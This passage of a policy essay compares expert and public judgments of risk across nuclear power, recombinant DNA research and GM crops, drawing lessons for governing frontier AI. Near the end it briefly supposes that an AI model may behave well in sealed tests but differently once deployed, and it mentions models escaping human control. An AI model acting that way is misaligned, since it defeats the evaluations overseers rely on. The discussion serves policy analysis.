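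How these accidents compare with the 1975 estimate depends on what one counts. The world's power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 reactor-years. The table uses rounded figures.

| What counts | Number | Reactor-years | One in | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents at American plants (Three Mile Island) | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4 |
| Accidents at light-water reactors, the type studied | 2 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 2.5 |
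| Accidents at all power reactors | 3 | 20,000 | 6,700 | 3 |
| Melted reactors, with Fukushima as three | 5 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 5 |
| Melted reactors plus three earlier partial melts | 8 | 20,000 | 2,500 | 8 |

Defenders of the estimate would leave out Chernobyl, whose design no Western country used for power. They would also leave out the three partial melts, at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, because those reactors were not cooled by water. Fukushima is harder to exclude, since its reactors closely resembled one of the two American plants that Rasmussen's team studied. Defenders can also count more reactors. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article named after the study's report number, compared the estimate with experience at American plants, then at light-water plants worldwide, and then at those plus the US Navy's reactors. It concluded that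 the estimate could not be too low.

If the true rate were one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more in 20,000 reactor-years would be about 8 percent. The record is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the specialists were too optimistic. Most of the counts fall within the study's own error margin of a factor of five, which is better than Lewis's group had reason to expect. Still, the public's expectation of serious accidents was a more useful guide to the future in 1975 than the specialists' estimate. At one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, a world with 440 reactors should have one about every 45 years, but it had three in the 32 years from 1979 to 2011.

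### How many people reactors kill

The public's view of the consequences matches the evidence less closely. Three Mile Island released little radiation, and nobody has firmly linked a death to it. At Chernobyl, two workers died on the night of the explosion, and 28 workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within months. Scientists can only project the later deaths from cancer. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies projected up to 4,000 among the most exposed people, and a later study led by the International Agency for Research on Cancer projected about 16,000 across Europe by 2065.

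At Fukushima, fear and haste did more harm than radiation. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) cites a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and a count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation by March 2015. Many of those who died were old or ill, and moving them was dangerous. The figures suggest that officials moved frail people too readily, though not that everyone should have stayed, since the evacuation also prevented some radiation exposure.

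Many laypeople in the 1970s expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year. That was not an absurd guess at the toll of the worst accident in history, since the higher projection for Chernobyl exceeds it, though those deaths are spread over eight decades. The Reactor Safety Study's summary made the danger look smaller than its own figures implied. It said that 100 reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people, but it counted only deaths soon after the accident. For an accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor per year, the same summary predicted 170 extra cancers a year, or about 5,000 if they continued for thirty years.

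Laypeople were much further off about nuclear power as a whole, because they compared it with too few alternatives. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* that European coal power stations killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year. Their estimates were about three deaths for gas and less than 0.1 for nuclear power. Nearly all the deaths from coal and gas came from air pollution during normal operation, not from memorable disasters.

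Nuclear power has a lower death rate than coal or gas even under high estimates of the deaths from accidents. Reactors have generated around 100,000 terawatt-hours since the industry began. If Chernobyl eventually kills 16,000 people and Fukushima 1,400, accidents will have killed 0.17 people per terawatt-hour, about 1/150 of the rate for coal. Greenpeace once estimated that Chernobyl would cause 93,000 cancer deaths, which would raise the rate to about one death per terawatt-hour, a third of the rate for gas.

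### Germany's phase-out

These rates imply that closing reactors while coal plants keep running will cause more deaths. Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors in 2011, within months of Fukushima, and two more by 2017. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates what would have happened without the closures. It uses a machine-learning model, trained on hourly data about German power plants, demand, weather and fuel prices, to predict how much each plant would have generated in each hour with and without the closures.

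Winters writes in *The Unintended Consequences* that the closures removed 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of it, and gas, lignite (a dirtier kind of coal) and trade with neighboring countries replaced most of the rest. Germany was building wind and solar power quickly, but Jarvis and colleagues assumed it would have built just as much without the closures. On that assumption, renewables that could have replaced coal replaced reactors instead.

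The Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) breaks down the cost, which comes to about $12 billion a year:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 1,100 extra deaths from air pollution in Germany, at $7.9 million each | $8.7 billion |
| 36 million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide, at $50 a tonne | $1.8 billion |
| Higher costs of electricity | $1.6 billion |

The phase-out's benefit was less than $200 million a year, based on an estimate that accident risk and waste cost about $3 per megawatt-hour. In the revised, published version of the paper, which uses data up to 2019, Jarvis and colleagues estimate that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Deschenes (2022) says in *Out of phase* that the result holds even if the phase-out sped up investment in renewables.

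The lower figure, €3 billion a year, is more favorable to Germany's decision. If an accident on the scale of Fukushima would cost €200 billion, slightly more than the Japanese government estimated in 2016, closing ten reactors would have to cut the chance of such an accident by 1.5 percentage points a year to be worth the expense. That is one in 670 for each reactor, six times the rate implied by the five reactors that have melted down. Germans could still justify the closures by giving extra weight to a catastrophe or by caring about the waste left to later generations, but the weight would have to be large, and they would also have to count the people killed by coal smoke.

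Critics have mostly questioned the study's scope, not its calculations. In Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, Mark Delucchi, a Berkeley researcher, said everyone already knew coal was likely to do more harm than nuclear power. He thought the important question was how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels. Jarvis replied that debate about the phase-out had focused on prices and carbon and treated air pollution as secondary at best.

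The damage also shrank with time. Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025), in *Nuclear phase-out can we catch up on CO2 emissions?*, compared Germany with a "synthetic" Germany, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it before the phase-out. Germany's fossil fuel emissions fell more slowly at first, but the gap had disappeared by 2023 because its renewables had grown faster. Renuart and Li, in *Environmental impact of 2011 Germany's nuclear shutdown*, used the same method for the early years and found that nitrogen oxide emissions fell by 7 percent between 2010 and 2015, compared with 14 percent had the shutdown not happened.

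Estimates of the total deaths from Germany's nuclear phase-out vary widely. A preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, gives 5,800 avoidable deaths, while *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, gives about 24,000. These figures come from models that multiply extra pollution by a rate of harm, because individual deaths can't be traced to a particular power station.

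Fear after Fukushima was only one cause of Germany's nuclear phase-out. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed around 2000 to close all reactors by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives, then returned to roughly the old date after Fukushima, when an estimated 250,000 people protested. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out. The deaths came from closing the reactors before the coal plants. A government could have closed the coal plants first and still respected the public's wish to be rid of both.

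### Japan's shutdown

Japan shut down all its reactors within fourteen months of the Fukushima accident and burned more imported coal, gas and oil, which raised electricity prices. Neidell and colleagues studied how the higher prices affected health by comparing cities as prices changed. Prices rose by up to 38 percent in regions that had depended on nuclear power and by much less elsewhere. A 10 percent price rise cut household electricity use by about 3 percent, and people cut back more in winter, when many Japanese heat their homes with electricity. Deaths on very cold days then rose more in places where electricity had become more expensive.

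They estimated 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, home to 28 percent of the population. If the rest of the country reacted the same way, the national total was over 4,500. An earlier draft, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), stated in its summary that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident. That claim depends on the extrapolation to the whole country, because the 1,280 deaths in the cities are slightly fewer than the accident's 1,362, which combines deaths from evacuation with those projected from radiation. The estimates also probably include some deaths that the shutdown did not cause, since oil prices peaked above $100 a barrel in 2012 and raised electricity bills.

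The government had also asked people to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that these campaigns increased deaths, mainly on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning. The news service Context reports their estimate as about 7,710 extra deaths a year. However, Neidell and colleagues found no clear effect of prices on deaths in hot weather, and heat deaths fell after the earthquake in the prefectures that cut electricity use most.

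Japan's shutdown of its reactors after the Fukushima accident was more than a concession to panic. The accident had shown that regulators had approved a plant without adequate defenses against a foreseeable tsunami, and it was reasonable to ask what else they had missed. Japan set up a new regulator and required reactors to meet stricter standards before restarting. It could have kept much of the safety benefit with fewer deaths by checking the most exposed plants first or by keeping electricity cheap for old people in winter.

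### What reassurance cost

People who dismissed public concern also did damage, though it is harder to count. According to an NRC history, some AEC officials in the United States wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, even though limited data made the results uncertain. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* recounts that the AEC kept an accident study from the public until someone leaked it to the group in 1973. The Reactor Safety Study's summary then compared the risk from reactors with the risk from meteorites. Lewis and colleagues found that people had misused the summary to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable. Rasmussen's team had said that "a broader segment of society" should make that judgment.

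Tokyo Electric Power, which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 meters could strike it, but did not raise the plant's defenses. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament later called the 2011 accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the company, the regulators and the government. Soviet officials waited about 36 hours to evacuate the town beside Chernobyl, and admitted the accident publicly only after Swedish monitors had detected radiation. In both cases, people were right to distrust official assurances, whatever their views on reactor physics. Nobody can say how much of the public's lasting distrust came from this conduct and how much from the accidents themselves or the association with nuclear weapons.

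Public pressure also made reactors safer. In the early 1970s, the Union of Concerned Scientists and citizens' groups challenged reactors' emergency cooling systems at hearings that led the AEC to set stricter requirements. Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, partly because critics objected to one agency both promoting and regulating the industry. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required better operator training, clearer control rooms and evacuation plans for people nearby. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. That fits the idea that the changes worked, but if the rate were one meltdown in 4,000 reactor-years, a run that long would still happen by chance about a third of the time.

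Neidell and colleagues cite research by Edson Severnini showing that safety shutdowns of nuclear plants after Three Mile Island led American utilities to burn more coal, which increased particle pollution. A regulator who responds only to accidents will tend to miss deaths from such pollution.

### Phase-outs in reverse

Both policy and opinion have since moved back toward nuclear power. South Korea put its phase-out on hold in 2022, and Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. Japan's government dropped its aim of relying less on nuclear power in February 2025, and in January 2026 Tokyo Electric Power restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first restart since the accident. Germany still shut its last three reactors in April 2023, and Taiwan shut its last in May 2025. That August, most voters in a Taiwanese referendum supported restarting it, but too few voted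 in favor for the result to count.

In Gallup's polls, American support for nuclear power rose from 44 percent in 2016 to 61 percent in 2025. In Japan, a 2023 poll by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* found a majority for restarting reactors for the first time since the Fukushima accident. German opinion had turned by the month the last reactors closed, when a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 percent thought the phase-out was wrong. Specialists had not sharply lowered their estimates of accident risk, but energy had become more expensive after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the accident was further in the past. Some of the earlier opposition therefore reflected how recent the accident was and how little people expected to pay for closing reactors. A government that dismantles a plant because of such opinion cannot easily undo it when opinion changes.

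### From reactors to frontier AI

The specialists had three years, a sound method and data on how often some parts fail, although Lewis's group found the data inadequate in many cases. The accident rate still turned out to be roughly three to five times their estimate, an error large enough to make the earlier $30 billion AI rule worth its cost. People who estimate the danger from frontier AI have even less data, and they cannot list the ways a system might fail as completely as engineers can for a reactor. The NRC later advised caution about any estimated rate of core damage below one in 100,000 per reactor-year because the analysis might have left something out. Very small estimates of AI risk deserve at least as much caution.

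The AEC lost credibility by promoting the technology it regulated, withholding an unwelcome study and using uncertain figures to reassure the public. An AI regulator or company could repeat each of these mistakes even if the models were safe. The harm from the nuclear phase-outs depended on what replaced the reactors, so anyone who wants to restrict frontier AI has to say what people will use instead, such as older models, human labor or models from a country with weaker rules, and whether that is safer.

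Reactors of similar design run for decades, so each safe year is evidence about the next, and three accidents were enough to correct the 1975 estimate. Developers replace frontier AI models within months, so no model runs long enough to provide a similar record for estimating AI risk.

The size of the worst case differs even more. Chernobyl's reactor exploded without a proper containment building and burned for days, which is close to the worst a power reactor can do, and Europe survived it. Because the harm has a limit, the comparison with coal holds even if the estimates are far off. If the accident toll were 100 times the figure for Chernobyl and Fukushima, reactors would still kill fewer people than coal, so the case for keeping them open did not need a precise estimate of the risk. For AI, the risk estimates of the Forecasting Research Institute's worried and skeptical groups were more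 than 150 times apart, and the worst outcome would kill everyone. Even at the skeptics' 0.12 percent, the expected toll of such a catastrophe would be about ten million deaths.

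## What the record of genetic engineering shows

In the 1970s biologists argued about whether genetic engineering posed an unprecedented danger, and from the late 1990s Europeans argued about the dangers of genetically modified (GM) crops. Both dangers were hypothetical when the arguments began, and specialists later found little sign of either. But the authorities handled public concern quite differently. One American city settled its dispute over the research in seven months, while the European Union (EU) took more than 25 years to loosen its rules on GM crops.

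### A meeting of scientists

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, usually a bacterium that copied the new DNA as it multiplied. They called the result recombinant DNA. The bacterium they used most was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some worried that a strain carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 a committee of leading researchers asked colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments until an international meeting could discuss them.

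The meeting took place at the Asilomar Conference Center in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that its purpose was to review the science and discuss how to deal with possible hazards. Nearly all the participants were scientists, and the organizers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out ethics and weapons. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* predicted great practical benefits but said there had been none yet.

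The participants agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Physical containment would run from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one. Biological containment, graded EK1 to EK3, meant using strains too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976.

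Scientists moved quickly from a voluntary pause to federal guidelines, in about two years. But the people who wanted to do the experiments also judged the danger, and nobody asked those who lived near the laboratories. The guidelines also did not bind research without federal funding.

### Nine citizens of Cambridge

In the summer of 1976, Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, took up their cause. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, published by a group of left-wing scientists, reports that the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council also asked for a review board.

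The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but Sullivan thought the supporters and opponents would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others had wanted biologists and geneticists. He rejected that idea because the city was involved only as a result of scientists' disagreement, and he doubted he could find qualified ones who had not already made up their minds.

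Sullivan appointed nine residents. The city's health commissioner was chairman, and the others included a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, a former councillor, an infectious disease specialist, a public health nurse and a nun who served as secretary to a hospital's board. According to Cambridge Day, a local news site, none had experience of biological research. They were not a random sample of the city, since Sullivan picked them and several had held office or worked in health care.

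The board could hire consultants, ask for laboratory designs and request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. Its members met twice a week for four months and listened to both sides like a jury. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. The members agreed unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported it, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board's work had impressed them.

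The council adopted nearly all the recommendations 9–0 on February 7, 1977, and even Vellucci voted in favor. Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the NIH guidelines to every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for the research. Laboratories also had to train their workers, use bacteria weakened to at least the EK2 level in P3 experiments, and monitor whether those bacteria survived in the workers' intestines. Each institution's safety committee needed at least one outside member. A new city committee reviewed every proposal and inspected the sites. A laboratory that broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. The city banned anything that required stricter containment than P3 with EK2.

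The ordinance also let the city's rules change with new evidence. They would follow any amendment to the NIH guidelines, but if the NIH lowered the containment level for some kind of experiment, the city committee had to approve such experiments itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines several times from 1978, as researchers gained experience and the feared epidemics did not happen. Sam Lipson, a city health official, told Cambridge Day that Cambridge stopped reviewing individual projects in 1981, as companies became interested in gene splicing. It instead gave permits to laboratories that met its containment and administrative requirements. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993) still required researchers to follow the federal guidelines, by then the 1986 edition and its amendments.

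Some scientists thought even this was too much. In 1981 the biologist Mark Ptashne complained in The Harvard Crimson's *Somerville Officials Debate DNA Law* that officials were legislating against hypothetical dangers. He had helped found the company whose plans neighboring Somerville was debating, but he was right that nobody had found a danger. Yet Cambridge became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology under these rules, and Lipson later argued that public oversight had been good for business. Companies would probably have come anyway to be near Harvard and MIT, but the rules evidently did not keep them out.

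### Europe stops approving crops

Most Europeans encountered GM crops as food, without a local hearing like the one in Cambridge. British shops sold GM tomato paste in the mid-1990s with little protest. According to The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, shipments of North American soya that mixed GM and ordinary beans had much more influence on opinion. People who wanted to avoid the GM beans could not tell which products contained them.

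Britain was also recovering from "mad cow" disease, or BSE. Ministers had said for years that British beef was safe, but in 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to humans, in whom it was fatal. In 1998 a scientist's claim that GM potatoes had harmed rats set off a public quarrel among specialists. That October, the EU stopped approving new GM crops. No law had suspended approvals, and the European authorities later denied that a moratorium existed.

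The British government went further than most in consulting the public. In the summer of 2003 it sponsored a national debate called GM Nation? and, according to Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, pledged to consider lay views as well as expert advice. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005) report in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* that about 20,000 people went to more than 600 open public meetings over six weeks, and that the organizers collected 36,553 questionnaires. Just over half of the people in the open debate wanted no GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances.

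The evaluators then commissioned a survey of 1,363 people, chosen to represent the population. Ipsos' *GM Food* sets the result beside earlier polls on whether people supported GM food:

| When pollsters asked | Support | Neither | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | 31% | 16% | 50% |
| June 1998 | 22% | 15% | 58% |
| February 2003 | 14% | 25% | 56% |
| June 2003 | 14% | 33% | 46% |
| July–September 2003 | 13% | 39% | 36% |

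If opponents were only twice as likely as everyone else to fill in a questionnaire, 36 percent opposition in the country would appear as 53 percent among the returned questionnaires. The two questions differed, so this may not be the whole explanation. Collecting more questionnaires would not have removed the bias. Opposition in the country was also falling during the meetings, as people moved to "neither" rather than to support.

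The organizers had foreseen part of the problem and, as a check, convened 77 members of the public in ten small groups. They claimed these groups showed that people at the open meetings were not so different from everyone else, which the psychologists Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed in *Nature*. The Open University's account shows that the groups did differ from the meetings. Few group members had a fixed position, and the groups wanted to delay GM crops rather than abandon them.

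Members of the small groups met twice, two weeks apart, and read about GM crops in between. By the second meeting they were more convinced of the medical benefits and also more worried about the risks. Times Higher Education put the increased worry in its headline, *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003). With 77 people and no comparison group that skipped the reading, the result is only suggestive, but it counts against the assumption that people worry about a technology because nobody has explained it to them.

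The debate had almost no effect on policy. Many participants had expected this. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) quotes the official report as saying they suspected the debate was "only a camouflage". Rowe and colleagues later found no clear sign that its results had influenced decisions. In March 2004 the government approved one kind of GM maize in principle and turned down GM beet and oilseed rape, largely because of farm trials that had measured the crops' effects on wildlife. The maize's manufacturer gave up on it within weeks.

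### Distrust, disgust and ignorance

Dread does not seem to have been the main source of opposition in Britain. In the 2003 survey, 31 percent agreed that GM food filled them with dread and 40 percent disagreed. But 79 percent wanted organizations separate from the government to regulate it. Only 19 percent felt confident that the government regulated it adequately, and the share who did not feel confident had risen from 41 to 55 percent in a year.

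*Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001), a study led by the sociologists Claire Marris and Brian Wynne, had found something similar. It compared what officials and companies believed about the public with what people said in 55 focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Many officials thought the public was ignorant and demanded zero risk, but the people in the focus groups took it for granted that life was full of risks. They asked why anyone needed GM crops, who would profit, whether regulators could stand up to large companies, and who would be responsible if something went wrong. They expected surprises, and they remembered how institutions had behaved in past cases such as BSE.

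Focus groups can draw out people's reasons but cannot show how common each reason is, and people may give more respectable reasons in company than the ones they act on alone. American surveys suggest less deliberate objections. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (2016), Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin found that 64 percent of a representative sample opposed GM food, and 71 percent of those opponents agreed that it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits or how small the risks. These absolute opponents were more easily disgusted than other people, and disgust predicted support for restrictions even after controlling for people's views of the risks and benefits.

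If they are right, a regulator who proved GM food safe would hardly change these people's minds. But people can easily tick a box that rejects GM food whatever its benefits without imagining a GM food that is harmless, which is hard to do. The psychologist Edward Royzman and colleagues argued in 2020 that most of the supposed absolutists did care about consequences and had not accepted the premise that the risks were small. Someone who distrusts the institutions that certify safety would give the same answers as an absolutist.

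In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019), Scott, Inbar, Rozin, Philip Fernbach and Nicholas Light found that Americans with more extreme opposition scored lower on tests of science and genetics but rated their own understanding of GM food higher. They found similar results in France and Germany and for gene therapy, but not for climate change. Better information could in principle help these opponents, but they would be the least likely to think they needed it.

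These studies conflict less than they seem to, because Fernbach and colleagues' strongest result is about the most extreme opponents, while most Britons who had doubts were not extreme. In the 2003 survey, 56 percent said they had mixed feelings and 17 percent strongly opposed GM food. A person also does not need to know genetics to notice that a regulator has misled her before. But someone who does not know that ordinary tomatoes contain genes can be wrong about the danger even if she is right to distrust the regulator, and her government has to deal with both the error and the distrust.

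### What may justify a ban

The United States, Canada and Argentina, which grow most of their soya from GM seed, challenged Europe's restrictions at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. Wynne and four other scholars sent the judges an *Amicus Curiae Brief* (Busch, Grove-White and colleagues, 2004). In a later article in the *Yale Journal of International Law*, they argued that trade judges should give governments more discretion where knowledge is uncertain and people disagree about what matters, because choosing which risks to assess depends on values.

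According to the WTO's (2006) summary of the ruling that followed, the panel found that there had been a moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003 and that it had caused undue delay, as had the handling of 24 of 27 individual products. The panel also ruled against all the bans that several countries had placed on crops the EU had already approved, because the bans were not based on risk assessments. WTO rules allow a temporary ban when there is too little evidence to assess a risk. But according to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the panel found that there was enough evidence to assess these crops, which Europe's own regulators had already done.

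The WTO panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe, as AFP reported in *WTO's decision on GM foods in Europe did not cover safety issues* (2006). It also declined to take the precautionary principle into account, so a government that wanted to ban a food as dangerous could not rely on its citizens' fear. In *European Communities*, a legal and economic review of the case, Howse and Horn think the panel should have paid more attention to scientists who questioned the original assessments. They also note that companies hold much of the information about their own products and that a WTO panel cannot summon them. The panel therefore could not resolve the public's complaint about who controlled the evidence.

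The panel accepted, however, that a measure that also had aims other than health and the environment might be legal under trade agreements that do not require a scientific basis. In 2015 the EU made a similar distinction in its own law, letting member states ban the growing of approved GM crops for reasons such as land use or farm policy. Most of them soon did so for all or part of their territory. A government could then cite its citizens' opposition to the crops without claiming that they were unsafe.

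### Safety and the cost of delay

In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Genetically Engineered Crops*, based on more than 900 studies. The committee found no substantiated evidence that GM crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in Western Europe, where they had eaten much less, and found no pattern that pointed to harm. It also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious problem on farms, and saw no sign that GM crops had made American yields grow faster. This evidence makes the health fears look mistaken, along with some of the larger promises.

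GM food offered rich consumers only modest benefits, so Europeans probably lost little by refusing it. Delay may have done much more harm elsewhere. According to a paper from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, the United States told the WTO panel that Europe's alleged moratorium had contributed to decisions by some poorer countries to restrict GM products and research.

The best-known case is Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to contain beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in countries where people eat little besides rice. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life years in a decade because of the delay in approving the rice. They also calculated that waiting would have looked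 worthwhile only if approval seemed to cost at least $199 million a year.

In their estimate, Wesseler and Zilberman assume that the rice was ready when the delay began, around 2002. The first version contained so little beta-carotene that children would have had to eat a great deal of it to benefit, and scientists did not announce a much richer version until 2005. Breeders then had to transfer the trait into varieties that farmers actually grow, and some early results yielded less than the original varieties. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover blame these problems for the delay more than they blame activists. If farmers could not have had a good variety before 2010, only about two years of Wesseler and Zilberman's decade of delay would count, a loss of some 280,000 life years.

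Stone and Glover's criticism does not entirely clear the regulators, because strict rules also slow the breeding and field trials needed to get the rice ready. More recent delays are easier to attribute. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for farmers in 2021, but in April 2024 an appeals court revoked the permit until the government proved that the rice was safe.

### Europe's new rules for gene editing

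In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that its 2001 GMO law also covered plants made with methods developed since then, such as CRISPR, which can change a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding any from another species. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), who favor reform, write in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that approval under the law often costs several tens of millions of euros, which only large multinationals can afford. The rules owed much to distrust of companies like Monsanto, but they kept out those companies' smaller competitors.

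The EU adopted a law on gene-edited plants on June 17, 2026. According to the European Commission, it will apply from July 17, 2028. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains that the law puts these plants into two categories. Plants with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will be exempt from most GMO rules. Plants with larger changes will still need a risk assessment, authorization and labels, and member states may ban growing them.

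Some of the law's limits do not depend on the size of the genetic change. A plant edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide cannot qualify for the lighter rules, and organic farmers may not use gene-edited plants of either kind. These exclusions make more sense as concessions to people who dislike a certain kind of farming than as safety measures. Seed bags will carry a label even for the lighter category, so that farmers can choose, but food will not, although Europeans objected to unlabeled soya in the 1990s. *New GMOs* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports a complaint that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

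### A Cambridge board for AI?

Sullivan's reason for choosing laypeople applies directly to frontier AI. Specialists disagree about the danger, and many work for the companies or campaign against them, so a neutral panel of experts would be hard to find. The Cambridge board also dealt with distrust by putting outsiders on safety committees and giving the city the power to inspect and close a laboratory. Similar powers could address the distrust of AI companies' leaders that Quinnipiac's pollsters found.

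Cambridge and GM Nation? also differed in timing. Cambridge's citizens met while the experiments were on hold and the council was waiting for their advice. The British debate came years after GM food had reached the shops, and nobody had agreed how its results would affect policy. A government that consults people about an AI model already used by millions should expect them to suspect, as in Britain, that the consultation is camouflage. A one-time board's advice might also be out of date by the time it reported, since developers replace frontier models within months. Cambridge's permanent committee is the better example to follow, because it reviewed new proposals as they came in and could recommend changes to the rules when the federal guidelines changed.

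Procedure does not explain all of the difference. The Cambridge dispute concerned a few laboratories in a university city, while the fight over GM crops concerned a whole continent's food soon after BSE. A British board of nine people with real power might have failed too. The Cambridge board also looks wise partly because the danger turned out to be small. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists who favored the research had the more polished argument. If a dangerous strain had escaped in 1978, people would now remember the board as nine amateurs persuaded by better speakers.

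The biologists also had ways to learn safely that AI developers may lack. They could weaken a bacterium, check whether it survived in a worker's gut, and relax the rules one step at a time. An AI model that behaves well in a sealed test may behave differently when it has access to the internet and a reason to act, and tests of one model provide limited evidence about a more capable successor. A city also can't do much about a technology that people can use from anywhere. In 1981 Vellucci reminded Somerville's aldermen how close their city was to Cambridge, because a plant in Somerville would have exposed Cambridge to the same risks whatever Cambridge's own ordinance required.

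Caution might also burden different groups in AI than it did in genetic engineering. Approval costs of tens of millions of euros shut small plant breeders out of Europe, but similar costs would matter less to companies that spend far more than that to train a frontier model. But rules that also covered smaller developers could strengthen the companies the public trusts least. The people who wait longest for a useful model may live in countries that had no part in the decision, as with Golden Rice.

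The Cambridge board largely agreed with most biologists, so its success does not show how a city would treat a panel that disagreed with them. If the board had recommended a permanent ban on P3 research, the council would have had to choose between its own citizens and most of the specialists. A government that sets up a similar board for AI would have to decide in advance how to handle such a conflict.

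## Can deliberation separate mistakes from values?

A government could sometimes avoid a conflict between citizens and specialists by asking each group different questions. Specialists would estimate how likely a catastrophe is and how much each rule would lower that chance. Citizens would judge how bad the catastrophe would be and what they would give up to prevent it. Sunstein and Kahan's group came close to this compromise by accepting that governments should respect people's values but need not respect every false belief.

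In the earlier example, a $30 billion safety rule cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, and it fails a cost-benefit test if the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Specialists would supply the two percentages. Citizens would supply the $10 trillion figure, because it depends partly on what people think lives and future generations are worth. If they valued avoiding the catastrophe at more than $30 trillion, the rule would pass the test with the same percentages.

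Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how the public might judge different proposals. Supporters of deliberation want ordinary citizens, usually chosen by lot, to hear balanced evidence and discuss it before giving an opinion.

### Analysis and discussion together

The US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, developed an influential version of this idea. In 1983 it urged agencies to distinguish clearly between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. Its 1996 report *Understanding Risk* went further, because scientists could assess a risk correctly and still leave out what the people exposed to it wanted to know. The report recommended an "analytic-deliberative process", in which officials, scientists and the people affected would combine analysis and deliberation at every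 stage. Analysis answers factual questions by rigorous methods that other experts can repeat, and deliberation is any process in which people discuss and consider an issue together.

An agency deciding whether developers must test frontier models before release might go through these steps:

1. The participants formulate the problem. Some may fear that a model will escape human control, while others worry about criminals using it, and the two fears call for different tests.
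2. They design the process by settling who takes part, how long it lasts and which questions need scientific study.
3. They choose which options to compare and which outcomes to count. Patients might ask the agency to count medicines that arrive late because of the tests.
4. Specialists gather and interpret evidence about those outcomes, and the other participants question their assumptions.
5. Together they write a synthesis of what they know, what remains uncertain and where they disagree.

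The agency then makes its decision, carries it out and evaluates the results. It can return to an earlier step whenever it learns something new.

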